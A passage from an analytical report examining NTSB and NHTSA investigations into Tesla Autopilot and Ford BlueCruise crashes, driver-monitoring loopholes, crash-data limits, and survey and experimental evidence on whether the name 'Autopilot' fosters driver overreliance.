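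The camera recorded the problem but did not prevent the crash. The 5-second timer reset whenever the driver looked at the road, however briefly, so a driver could look at a screen for 4 seconds, glance up, and repeat this for the rest of the journey without an alert. Ford was right to check the driver's eyes instead of the hands, but its system had much the same loophole as in 2016, when Brown could avoid alerts by briefly putting his hands on the wheel.

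The system also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something held up in front of it. Investigators tested this with a stand-in driver and a phone held vertically, and the board concluded that the driver in Philadelphia could have used her phone in her line of sight without setting off an alert. The camera could not detect drowsiness or drunkenness either, because Ford had designed it only to detect distraction.

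### What the Ford drivers could have known

Neither probable cause includes a lack of understanding by the driver. On its outcomes page, the NTSB describes the problem with partial automation in general as complacency, which can lead to unintentional mind-wandering or deliberate misuse. Drivers can do either even when they know the car needs supervision.

Ford told drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times and warned that BlueCruise "does not relieve you of your responsibility". Ford also warned that the adaptive cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but left out the limit that mattered in these crashes. It had designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors had never detected moving, when the car was going faster than 65 mph. Ford's reason was that at high speed the sensors could mistake a sign or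 a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for nothing would endanger the traffic behind.

Both Fords were above that speed. A driver who had studied the whole manual would have known to watch the road, but not that the cruise control would not try to slow for a stopped car. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, might still have reacted, but Ford told investigators it would not expect the system to do so reliably at night, at high speed and with a stationary target. Brown had been in a similar position with crossing trucks eight years earlier.

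The board could usefully have asked for clearer information about the cut-off, but none of its six new recommendations in 2026 did so, and none concerned a name or a manual. Two went to Ford. The board asked the company to make its driver-monitoring camera add up short glances away from the road, distinguish the road from objects in front of it and alert drivers through more than one sense. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is running and to do more against speeding, because drivers could set the cruise speed as much as 20 mph above the limit even with Ford's speed-limiting function on. In the other four recommendations, the board asked the government for rules and guidelines, including a requirement for effective driver monitoring.

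Ford's public response resembled Tesla's earlier ones. According to Newsday, Ford says BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention.

The two crashes are weak evidence of how much a name contributes to overreliance, because BlueCruise differs from Autopilot in more than its name. Hands-free driving may lead drivers to trust the system more, while the camera counteracts this by monitoring their eyes.

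A fair comparison would need the number of crashes per mile for each system on similar roads. In 2017, the board's recommendation H-17-40 called on NHTSA to make manufacturers report crashes and the miles people drive with these systems switched on. By 2020, the board had graded NHTSA's response unacceptable. In the BlueCruise report, it found that manufacturers still differed in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them, so NHTSA's data were probably incomplete.

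## NHTSA, 2016–2024: from no defect to a criticism of the name

NHTSA, the agency that can press for a recall, took almost eight years to reach a view of Autopilot close to the NTSB's. It opened its first investigation seven weeks after Joshua Brown died and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It opened a second in 2021, and Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023. Four months later, NHTSA published its evidence and criticised the name at the end.

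### No defect, January 2017

The first investigation examined only whether Autopilot or the automatic emergency braking in 43,781 Teslas "may not function as designed". In NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), dated 19 January, the Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) reported no defect in either system and no incident in which one of them had failed to perform as designed. The narrow question made this finding almost inevitable, because Tesla had never designed its cars to brake for a crossing truck. NHTSA added that closing the case did not mean that no defect existed.

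ODI considered misuse by drivers. It cited a 1975 appeals court ruling on General Motors wheels, under which a risk from ordinary and foreseeable abuse by owners can count as a safety defect. NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what kinds of misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who were distracted, fell asleep, used Autopilot on unsuitable roads or were confused about whether it was on. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's work on misuse appeared to have "addressed the unreasonable risk to safety".

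This was a judgement about how Tesla had designed the system. NHTSA did not report how often Tesla's customers looked away from the road, or how many of them used Autopilot on roads like the one where Brown died. In its conclusion, the agency told drivers to read all the instructions and warnings, but in a footnote it acknowledged that they do not always do so and that manufacturers must therefore design for the inattentive driver.

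In another footnote, NHTSA wrote that other jurisdictions had raised concerns about the name "Autopilot" and that the issue was "outside the scope of this investigation". That is reasonable for an inquiry into whether equipment worked as designed, but it is harder to defend alongside the section on misuse, because what drivers believe about a system affects how they are likely to misuse it. The agency knew that some drivers were mistaken. IBTimes UK reported that NHTSA spoke of "confusion" over what Autopilot could do and wanted buyers to hear about its limits at the point of sale.

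Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, objected to the closure. It complained of "unseemly haste" and suggested that the officials responsible might be looking for jobs in the car industry, but gave no evidence in its complaint that they were. The closing report's weakness was its statistics.

### The 40 percent claim

NHTSA had also written that the crash rate of the Teslas it studied fell by almost 40 percent after Tesla installed Autosteer. Elon Musk quoted the sentence on Twitter the same day, and Bloomberg said in a headline that the figure had vindicated Autopilot. NHTSA did not publish the underlying data.

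Quality Control Systems Corp., a small statistics firm in Maryland, sued for the data and received it in November 2018, 641 days after first asking. Its 2019 paper, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, set out how NHTSA had made the calculation. The agency had counted 86 airbag deployments in about 65 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in about 236 million miles afterwards, a fall of 39 percent from 1.33 to 0.81 per million miles.

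For many cars, Tesla had supplied the last odometer reading before Autosteer was installed and the next one after it, but not the reading at installation. NHTSA left out the miles driven between the two readings. This affected 8,881 cars, and most of the missing miles belonged to cars with very little recorded driving before Autosteer. Leaving those miles out made the crash rate before Autosteer look too high.

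Only 5,714 cars, 13 percent of the total, had an exact reading at installation and complete data from before and after it. Among these cars, the rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. This increase does not show that Autosteer caused crashes. The firm's model gave the strange result that cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash, and the firm added the condition "if these data are to be believed". The data are too poor to support either number.

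Even a sound figure would have been of limited use. NHTSA compared all miles driven before and after Autosteer was installed, whether or not Autopilot was on, so the result could not show how safely people drove while using it. But a federal regulator had told the public that cars with Autosteer crashed far less, and that could only encourage drivers to trust it.

### The NTSB's criticism and a refusal

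In its Mountain View report three years later, the NTSB listed gaps in the closed investigation. It wrote that ODI had described Tesla's check for hands on the wheel without testing whether the alerts kept drivers engaged. ODI had examined the steps Tesla took against misuse, but not how much misuse was occurring. It had also noted which roads Autopilot was meant for without analysing what would happen if people kept using it elsewhere. The board included these points in finding 21, writing that ODI had "failed to thoroughly investigate" Autopilot's design.

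The NTSB thought evidence on misuse was available, because Tesla held logs from its cars that could show where and how people used Autopilot. When the NTSB asked for studies of drivers' habits, Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had no such data analysis and relied on sources such as customer complaints, service visits and engineering experience, which he called "subjective and anecdotal". So in 2020 neither Tesla nor NHTSA had measured how people used Autopilot.

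In recommendation H-20-2, the board asked NHTSA to evaluate Teslas with Autopilot and determine whether the system's limits, the foreseeability of misuse, and drivers' ability to use it outside its operational design domain posed an unreasonable risk to safety. The board also asked NHTSA to make Tesla correct any defect it found. It did not ask for a review of the name or of what owners believed.

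NHTSA (2020) rejected the NTSB's recommendation on 22 June 2020. Its deputy director, James Owens, wrote that the agency had not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot was warranted, and asked the board to close the recommendation. He wrote that Level 2 systems require an attentive driver and are meant to assist that driver, not to relieve them of responsibility. This is true by definition, but it doesn't answer the board's point that drivers were predictably failing to supervise the car.

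Owens gave a fuller answer on H-17-38, the older request for a way to verify that Level 2 systems are limited to suitable conditions. He argued that manufacturers' systems differed widely and could change overnight with a software update, and that the conditions to check included weather, light, traffic and type of road. Federal standards must be objective and practicable, and he said one that covered all of this would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible". He also noted that a car that worked only on mapped roads, the kind of limit the board wanted, would be hard to test on a track.

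The argument is somewhat persuasive against a general standard but much less so against H-20-2, which concerned one company's product and required no new standard.

The NTSB still lists H-20-2 on its recommendations web page with no closing date, although it marks several others as closed. The board also remained dissatisfied with NHTSA. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that in March 2026, when the board considered the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, member Thomas Chapman accused the regulator of a "lack of leadership" on driver assistance.

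### The fire trucks

Less than 14 months after Owens's letter, NHTSA opened the investigation he had declined to open, prompted by Teslas repeatedly hitting emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021) lists eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla on Autopilot or TACC crashed at a scene that first responders were attending. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, at scenes with flashing lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board. The earliest was the Culver City crash, which the NTSB had already investigated.

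The preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, covered about 765,000 cars. NHTSA said it would assess how Tesla monitored and enforced drivers' engagement and where Autopilot could operate, which is much of what H-20-2 had requested. It also sent questions to twelve other manufacturers to compare their systems with Tesla's. In June 2021, the agency had issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems.

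In June 2022 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002. By then it had identified 16 crashes at emergency or road maintenance scenes, all on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended people to use Autopilot. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reported that in crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. Forward collision warning sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

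In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although the cars had detected every driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no alert about driver engagement until the last minute before impact, and four gave none at all during the final stretch on Autopilot. These drivers had satisfied the car's check but failed to respond to a fire engine or police car in their lane.

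The drivers in these eleven crashes had mostly followed Autopilot's rules, at least as far as the car could tell. That is much stronger evidence against using steering-wheel torque to monitor attention than the NTSB had been able to gather from single crashes. Brown, for example, had kept his hands off the wheel for nearly all of his drive, so a defender of Autopilot could say that he had ignored its rules.

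NHTSA also looked closely at 191 other crashes and set aside 85, because something outside the Tesla had caused them or the data were inadequate. In about half of the remaining 106, the driver did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be driving in conditions that Tesla's manual warned about, such as rain, ice or roads with cross traffic. Car logs were available for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of these the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash. This is weak evidence that the driver had been paying attention earlier, because a driver who sees a crash coming will grab the wheel.

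The agency's reasoning about misuse had also shifted. It now wrote in the main text that driver misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly when the system's design or operation makes the misuse foreseeable. It had cited the same legal principle in a footnote in 2017, before accepting Tesla's account of its safeguards.

### The recall

Between 16 October and 4 December 2023, NHTSA and Tesla met several times to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions. Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on 12 December. It covered 2,031,220 cars built between October 2012 and 7 December 2023, every model Tesla then sold that had Autosteer.

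In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Tesla said that in certain circumstances the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls might not be sufficient to prevent drivers from misusing it. These controls are the checks and alerts that keep a driver engaged. Tesla estimated that 100 percent of the recalled cars had this defect and identified nine warranty claims that might be related.

The remedy was a software update that Tesla sent to the cars over the air. What each car received depended on its hardware, but Tesla listed these changes:

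- more prominent visual alerts;
- a simpler way of switching Autosteer on and off;
- extra checks when the driver switched Autosteer on, when the driver used it off controlled-access highways, and when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs;
- suspension of Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility for the car.

Tesla did not list a new name, or any change to its advertising. It gave the recalled component as "Vehicle Software".

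The remedy only partly met the NTSB's earlier request, H-17-41. Tesla stated in the recall report that Autosteer was "designed and intended for use on controlled-access highways" unless it was working with a separate feature for city streets. In 2020 it had told the NTSB that limits on where a system can be used did not apply to a Level 2 system. The new software would check the driver more on other roads, but the listed changes include nothing that would stop Autosteer from running there, so it could presumably still have steered the car on US 441, where Jeremy Banner died.

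According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update by January 2026.

Tesla wrote in the recall report that it was acting to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis." It also repeated that the driver is the operator of the car and must keep hands on the wheel and attention on the road. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla called the recall voluntary. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion" in the recall filing. The two did agree that the controls might be insufficient, but NHTSA's summary did not mention that Tesla had disputed the agency's analysis.

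### What 956 crashes can show

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22-002, published a summary of its crash analysis, and opened a follow-up query into whether the recall had worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. ODI studied video, data recorders and logs in depth for the 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022. For the 510 from August 2022 to August 2023, all reported under the Standing General Order, it relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives, had video and logs for only some, and gave each assessment a confidence level. The evidence therefore differs in quality between the two sets, although NHTSA said that they led to similar conclusions.

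| How ODI classified the crash | 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 |
| Tesla lost grip with Autosteer on, as on a wet road | 53 | 92 | 145 |
| Driver switched Autosteer off without meaning to | 55 | 56 | 111 |
| Driver was using Full Self-Driving Beta, a more ambitious Tesla system | 15 | 60 | 75 |
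| Another vehicle was at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 |
| Too little data | 66 | 65 | 131 |
| Autopilot not fully engaged, or crash unrelated | 31 | 50 | 81 |
| Other | none listed | 37 | 37 |
| Total | 446 | 510 | 956 |

ODI based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set the other 489 aside. Headlines that give 956 as the number of Autopilot crashes therefore overstate it by a factor of about two, though the true number could be higher than 467 because ODI lacked the data to classify 131 crashes.

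The 211 frontal crashes are the most relevant to overreliance. Thirteen of them were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA reported 49 injuries across all 211, but its own table lists those 49 for the first 143 crashes only and gives no injury count for the other 68, so the real total is probably higher.

ODI could measure how long the hazard was visible before the crash in 109 of the 143 crashes in the first set. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, between 5 and 10 seconds in 40, between 2 and 5 seconds in 42, and less than 2 seconds in 8. An attentive driver would therefore have had at least 5 seconds to react in 59 of the 109, a little over half. At 65 mph, a car covers about 480 feet in 5 seconds, well over its stopping distance.

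In 82 percent of 135 incidents with usable data, the drivers did not brake or did so less than a second before impact, and in 78 percent they did not steer or did so equally late. NHTSA added that the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's pre-recall criteria for driver engagement. One of its examples was nearly identical to the Williston and Delray Beach crashes. In July 2023, in Warrenton, Virginia, a Model Y on a rural highway with cross traffic hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer, and someone died.

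These figures are good evidence that most of the crashes were avoidable and that Tesla's check did not catch inattention, but they are limited evidence about drivers' trust in Autopilot. ODI timed each hazard from when an attentive driver would have been able to see it, which can be before it was clearly a hazard. For example, a truck waiting at a side road is visible long before it pulls out.

Selection bias is a larger problem, because ODI studied only crashes and so left out drivers who looked up and braked in time. The 82 percent figure therefore does not show how common inattention is among people using Autopilot. NHTSA gave no matching figures for drivers without automation, who also run into things they had time to see, so nobody can tell how much of the late braking was due to the system.

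The other two groups involved different mistakes. In the 111 crashes in the third row, the driver had turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without noticing, while TACC kept the car moving. Of the 55 in the first set, 43 happened within 5 seconds. In 2017 NHTSA had described such confusion as isolated events. A different name would do little to solve this problem, because these drivers were wrong about whether the system was on.

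### The gaps in the data

NHTSA said it had not calculated a crash rate because Tesla does not know about every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. A car can report a crash only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and Tesla largely receives data only when an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, has fired. In NHTSA's national data for 2021, airbags deployed in only 18 percent of crashes reported to police.

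This undermines Tesla's main argument for the system's safety. In 2016 the company called the evidence "unequivocal" that Autopilot, with a driver's oversight, was safer than manual driving. It typically publishes its crash rates as miles driven per deployment of such a device, which leaves out most ordinary crashes. The rates may still be useful for comparing Teslas with each other, if they miss a similar share of crashes with and without Autopilot, but they can't be compared with the police figures for all cars.

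Other manufacturers' crash data also has gaps. Most of those NHTSA questioned rely on customers to report a crash, so they learn of fewer crashes, and Tesla's larger numbers partly reflect better reporting. NHTSA acknowledged this, but thought that better data did not fully explain the difference, and said that it had relied instead on the circumstances of each crash. That is a sensible way to look for a defect in Autopilot, but it does not show that drivers of other makes would have done better, because NHTSA published no similar analysis of their crashes.

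The second set depends mainly on Tesla's own reports. In August 2025 ODI opened an audit after finding that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). Some crashes from 2022 and 2023 may therefore have reached the agency too late for the analysis. That would make the count too low, but it wouldn't weaken the finding that attentive drivers could have avoided the crashes it does include.

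### The "critical safety gap"

According to NHTSA's closing document, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Autopilot did a lot of the driving and let people use it in many places, but had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged. NHTSA said this mismatch produced a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected the system to do and what it could do, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

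NHTSA had evidence for the first and last steps of this argument. ODI had examined other companies' systems and found Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks with so much capability, and it had the crash data. For the middle step, NHTSA presented no measurements of drivers' expectations. It inferred them from the crashes, much as the NTSB had inferred Brown's lack of understanding from his log.

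The inference fits some drivers better than others. Someone who believes that Autopilot will stop for a parked fire engine has the false expectation that NHTSA described. Walter Huang did not have that expectation about the barrier in Mountain View, because he knew that the car steered towards it. A driver like him can be inattentive for the other reason NHTSA gave, which is that the car allowed it. Huang's crash happened in the period that the first set covers, but NHTSA did not say whether it was among the 143.

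NHTSA also changed what it meant by "misuse." Its earlier definition covered only deliberate disregard of known limits, so it excluded drivers who overestimated the car. In 2024 NHTSA used the word for drivers whose expectations were wrong and whose cars had detected no violation of Tesla's rules. This is close to Parasuraman and Riley's broader sense of the word, and it shifts part of the responsibility from the driver to the designer.

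### The paragraph on the name

In the last paragraph of the crash summary, NHTSA wrote that the name "Autopilot" does not suggest a Level 2 assistance feature and instead "elicits the idea of drivers not being in control". The agency said that the term may lead drivers to overestimate what the automation can do and may invite them to trust it too much. It added that other manufacturers generally use more conservative words such as "assist", "sense" or "team", which imply that the driver and the car work together under the driver's supervision.

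NHTSA stated its view of the word's meaning as a fact, but the word's effect on drivers only as a possibility. That caution was right, because the paragraph cites no survey, experiment or interview. The agency also did not identify a crash in which the name had misled the driver, and the categories in its analysis do not cover what drivers believed. It had asked Tesla and the other companies for their communications to customers, and its human factors specialists had reviewed publications on partial automation. They may have had research on names in mind, but the reader cannot tell which research. NHTSA, a regulator, was making essentially the same argument that Christopher Hart had made in his 2017 statement on Williston.

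The criticism of the name comes in a section comparing Autopilot with other makers' systems, where the naming convention was the last of six things ODI compared. Just before it, NHTSA described the mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and its permissive capabilities, and then how it responded to manual steering. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted, and then Autosteer switched off. The other systems ODI tested let the driver steer, paused lane centring and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

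A driver who finds that the car resists help may conclude that it doesn't need any, whatever Tesla calls the system. This makes the effect of the name hard to separate from the effect of the design, and NHTSA did not try. In the document giving its reasons for closing the investigation, NHTSA attributed drivers' greater confidence to Autopilot's "higher control authority and ease of engagement", meaning how strongly it controlled the car and how easily drivers could turn it on. It did not mention the name there as a cause.

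NHTSA's comparison with other manufacturers' names is fairly accurate. The three systems AAA tested alongside Tesla's in 2018 all had "Assist" in their names, although two also had "pilot". General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise use none of the three words NHTSA praised, but their names suggest less automation than "Autopilot" does.

NHTSA did not list the name Autopilot as part of the defect or ask Tesla to change it. By then Tesla had settled the terms of its recall, which dealt only with what the software did.

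## What surveys and experiments say about the effect of the name

Christopher Hart in 2017 and NHTSA in 2024 both criticized the name "Autopilot" without offering measurements to support this. By 2024, however, researchers had asked about two thousand American drivers what they thought was safe to do while using systems with that name and others. One team had also taught people to use the same car under two names and recorded how they drove it.

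### Why a crash cannot isolate a name

Investigators cannot tell from a crash how much the name "Autopilot" affected the driver's attention. The driver had heard the name, but had also used a car that steered itself well most of the time, accepted Tesla's on-screen warnings and, usually, chosen to buy a Tesla. Any of these could affect how closely someone watches the road, and Tesla did not sell the same system to similar people under another name for comparison. Comparing Autopilot with Cadillac's Super Cruise does not isolate the name's effect either, because Super Cruise also monitors drivers differently, runs only on mapped highways and probably attracts different buyers.

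Researchers can get around this by changing only the name. A survey does so cheaply by asking randomly chosen people about different names, but it records only what they believe. An experiment on the road can also record what they do, but it is expensive, so it tends to be small and short.

Another difficulty is that "Autopilot" is a well-known Tesla product as well as an ordinary word. In the online surveys in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023), people who trusted a car brand more also had more initial trust in fully automated driving. So a person who admires Tesla may expect more of "Autopilot" than of a system with the same name on another company's car.

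### What the word suggests

Academic work on these names began soon after the Williston crash. In *What's in a Name* (2017), Abraham, Seppelt and colleagues asked people online how much automation they expected from driver-assistance features based on their names. People expected less automation from names containing "Cruise". Names containing "Assist" seemed to confuse them about whether the system was assisting the driver or the driver was assisting the system. NHTSA later praised "assist" as one of the more cautious words, though it may cause some confusion.

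Nees (2018), in *Drivers' Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, had drivers rate who 13 terms implied was responsible for steering, controlling speed, and monitoring, from 1 (entirely the human) to 7 (entirely the vehicle). Several terms implied something different from what the systems could do. According to Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Nees found that drivers associated "Autopilot" with higher levels of automation than they did the brand names of other Level 2 systems. Nees used an online sample and called the findings exploratory.

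The best-known figure comes from *What's In A Name?* (2018), a report by the motoring club AAA, which found that 40 percent of Americans expected partially automated systems "with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist" to be able to drive the car by themselves. AAA blamed the names in its headline, but without a plainer name for comparison, the figure does not show that they caused the mistake. It also combines the three names, so it does not show whether Autopilot misled people more than the other two.

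The IIHS, the insurers' research group, ran a better test in 2018, a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 system names, picked at random, so about 800 people answered questions about each name. They asked whether various things would be safe to do while the system was running, but did not mention the car brands or explain what the systems did.

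In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), Autopilot had the highest share of people answering "safe" for every behaviour, including reading a book, texting, talking on a cellphone and looking at the scenery. Forty-eight percent thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 percent or less for each of the other names. Given the sample sizes, that gap is much too large to be chance. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the other systems.

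InsideEVs' *IIHS* reports that 27 percent of respondents approved of hands-free driving with Super Cruise. This is strange because Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel. People who knew only the systems' names were more likely to approve of hands-free driving in a Tesla, which told drivers to hold the wheel, than in a Cadillac, which did not require it.

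The IIHS survey is strong evidence that the name "Autopilot" makes people think they can do more behind the wheel than the names of other systems do. It is weaker evidence that the word alone does this, because by 2018 many respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's and had read about it. Few respondents had driven a car with such a system, and people who tell an interviewer that texting would be safe may not text while driving at 70 mph.

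Later writers have sometimes overstated what the 48 percent figure covers. Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?*, report that 48 percent of drivers thought it safe to be distracted by gadgets such as phones while using a partially automated system. The figure applied only to Autopilot, and only to taking hands off the wheel.

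### The same car under two names

Singer and Jenness ran an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity. In 2019 they recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never driven a Level 2 car. All of them used the same car, a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, but the researchers covered the logos and gave the system an invented name, "AutonoDrive" in half the conditions and "DriveAssist" in the other half. Participants learned about the system from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road, then drove about 31 miles on a quiet Maryland freeway with a researcher beside them.

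The invented names kept a system's fame from affecting the results, since nobody could have read about AutonoDrive. But the researchers changed much more than the name. The AutonoDrive materials stressed what the system could do, and the DriveAssist materials stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive guide had a photograph of a smiling driver with hands behind the head. In the AutonoDrive video, the narrator read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher threw up his hands to show that the car was steering. Both versions contained the same safety information, and neither contained anything false.

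After the training, all but two of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. Still, in each of the eight scenarios the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the other group that the system would act to avoid a collision. In most of these scenarios, the system probably would not have done enough. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to eat, hold a phone conversation or drive faster than usual with the system on.

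Some of the difference carried over to the road:

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Both hands away from the wheel, first stretch of the drive | 61% of the time | 81% |
| Both hands away from the wheel, all stretches analysed | 77% of the time | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, all stretches analysed | 54% of the time | 70% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to take the wheel after the system handed back control | 6% of drivers | 23% |
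| Knew after driving that the system does not respond to vehicles beside the car | 84% of drivers | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 11% of drivers | 42% |

The difference in how quickly drivers took back control was not statistically significant, and the researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take the wheel. Drivers were allowed to take their hands off the wheel with this system, so doing so is a sign of confidence rather than misuse. Singer and Jenness did not report how long drivers looked away from the road, which is the behaviour that mattered in the Williston and Mountain View crashes.

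They also wrote that they could not determine how much the name had contributed, because the tone, pictures and emphasis changed along with it. In the journal version of the experiment, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* (2024), Singer, Tefft and colleagues drew their conclusion about training that plays up capabilities and did not single out the name. This limits the experiment's use as evidence against Tesla, whose consent screen and manual were closer in content to the DriveAssist version, although its publicity was not.

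The last row of the table shows that many of the AutonoDrive participants noticed that the name oversold the system, but the group as a whole still overestimated it. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding can influence even people who know it is misleading. The driver in the Culver City crash told investigators that "Autopilot" was inaccurate, yet he had stopped watching the road. The experiment does not prove that the name affected him, but it suggests that his remark doesn't rule that out.

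The evidence that prior information affects attention is somewhat better, though it does not concern names. Singer and Jenness describe a 2018 German simulator study in which Körber and colleagues gave some people introductory material that encouraged trust and others material that lowered it. People in the first group looked away from the road more, responded more slowly to an emergency and were more likely to crash. The simulated car had a Level 3 system, which lets drivers look away until it asks them to take over, so the result may not apply to Autopilot.

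In a more recent experiment, reported in *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 employees of Germany's federal highway research institute short videos of displays for seven automated systems. One group saw descriptive German names such as "Assisted Mode", along with brief reminders of the driver's duties. The other saw marketing-style English names, such as "Premium Cruise" and "Ultimate Pilot", and no reminders. On average, the first group answered correctly about their own role 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the second.

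The reminders probably account for much of that gap, since more than half of the first group said they had relied on them. The language also differed. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on which activities the systems allowed, such as watching a film or taking a nap, and this question comes closest to measuring overreliance. The study, in which nobody drove a car, gives reasonable support for telling drivers plainly what their job is, but it adds little evidence on whether a name like Autopilot causes inattention.

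### Whether driving corrects the belief

InsideEVs wrote in its account of the IIHS survey that the abilities and limitations of such systems "become clear" once people start using them. If so, a misleading name would matter only for the first few drives. Singer and Jenness similarly predicted that the gap between their two groups would shrink after the drive.

The gap between the groups did shrink on the collision questions. Before driving, the groups differed significantly on all eight scenarios, and afterwards on only three. This was because the DriveAssist group had become significantly more confident in five of the eight, while the AutonoDrive group had not become more cautious. Half an hour of good driving by the car had undone part of the DriveAssist group's careful training. On a separate question, the share of DriveAssist participants who wrongly thought the car would slow down for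 a tight curve rose from 27 percent to 62 percent.

Singer and Jenness compare this with two earlier studies of adaptive cruise control. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of the system before three sessions in a simulator. One description was accurate, one left out potential problems, and one added problems that the system did not have. People's beliefs became more accurate as they used the system, and those who had not read about the potential problems ended up trusting it least. In 2015 Beggiato, Krems and two colleagues had 15 people drive a real car ten times on the same route. Drivers tended to forget the limits that they had learned about in training but never met on the road.

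Experience therefore seems to correct a driver's false belief only when the driver meets a situation that tests it. Walter Huang learned where his car steered wrongly because it did so repeatedly at one spot. Joshua Brown could drive more than 45,000 miles without learning how his car would respond to a truck crossing in front of him. If a name gives a driver the wrong idea about what the car will do in a rare event, months of ordinary driving may not correct it.

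Salehi and colleagues found errors of this kind among people who had used Autopilot itself. Ten Iowa commuters, all owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, drove a Model S on an interstate for a working week. Nine gave interviews afterwards. Eight of the nine knew not to use the system on ice, but only two knew that it would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights, and four thought it would handle all three. They had used Autopilot only on a divided highway, where they encountered none of these.

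The study had nine participants, didn't compare the name with another, and didn't interview participants before their week of driving, so it can't show where their mistakes came from. The participants had also had two training sessions, so they may have understood the car better than most new owners. But their mistakes were about crossing traffic and junctions, and such mistakes matter most on a road like the one where Jeremy Banner died.

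### Tesla's owners and the argument from aviation

In October 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, asked Tesla to stop using the name "Autopilot" because he thought it implied that drivers need not pay attention. Tesla replied, according to VentureBeat, that the aerospace industry had long used the word for a system that shares the work with a person. A spokesperson added that, as in an aircraft, a driver who uses Autopilot properly has less to do and is safer than one driving entirely by hand.

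Tesla then commissioned a survey of its German customers from puls Marktforschung, which interviewed 675 owners online for about three minutes each between 4 and 8 November 2016 (*Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot*, 2016). Fortune (2016) reported that 98 percent of respondents to the seven-question survey understood that the driver must keep control at all times. According to CarBuzz's *Tesla Avoids Legal Issues By Proving 93% Of Buyers Know Autopilot's Limits*, 99 percent had used Autopilot, and 7 percent said the name had made them believe the car was fully autonomous.

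The market-research firm concluded, in a passage that Electrek reproduced, that the name "did not cause the customers to believe that the car is fully autonomous". By the firm's own figures, though, the name had led about 47 of the 675 customers to believe this. CarBuzz's headline is wrong in the other direction. The remaining 93 percent denied that the name had misled them in this way, which does not mean that they knew Autopilot's limits.

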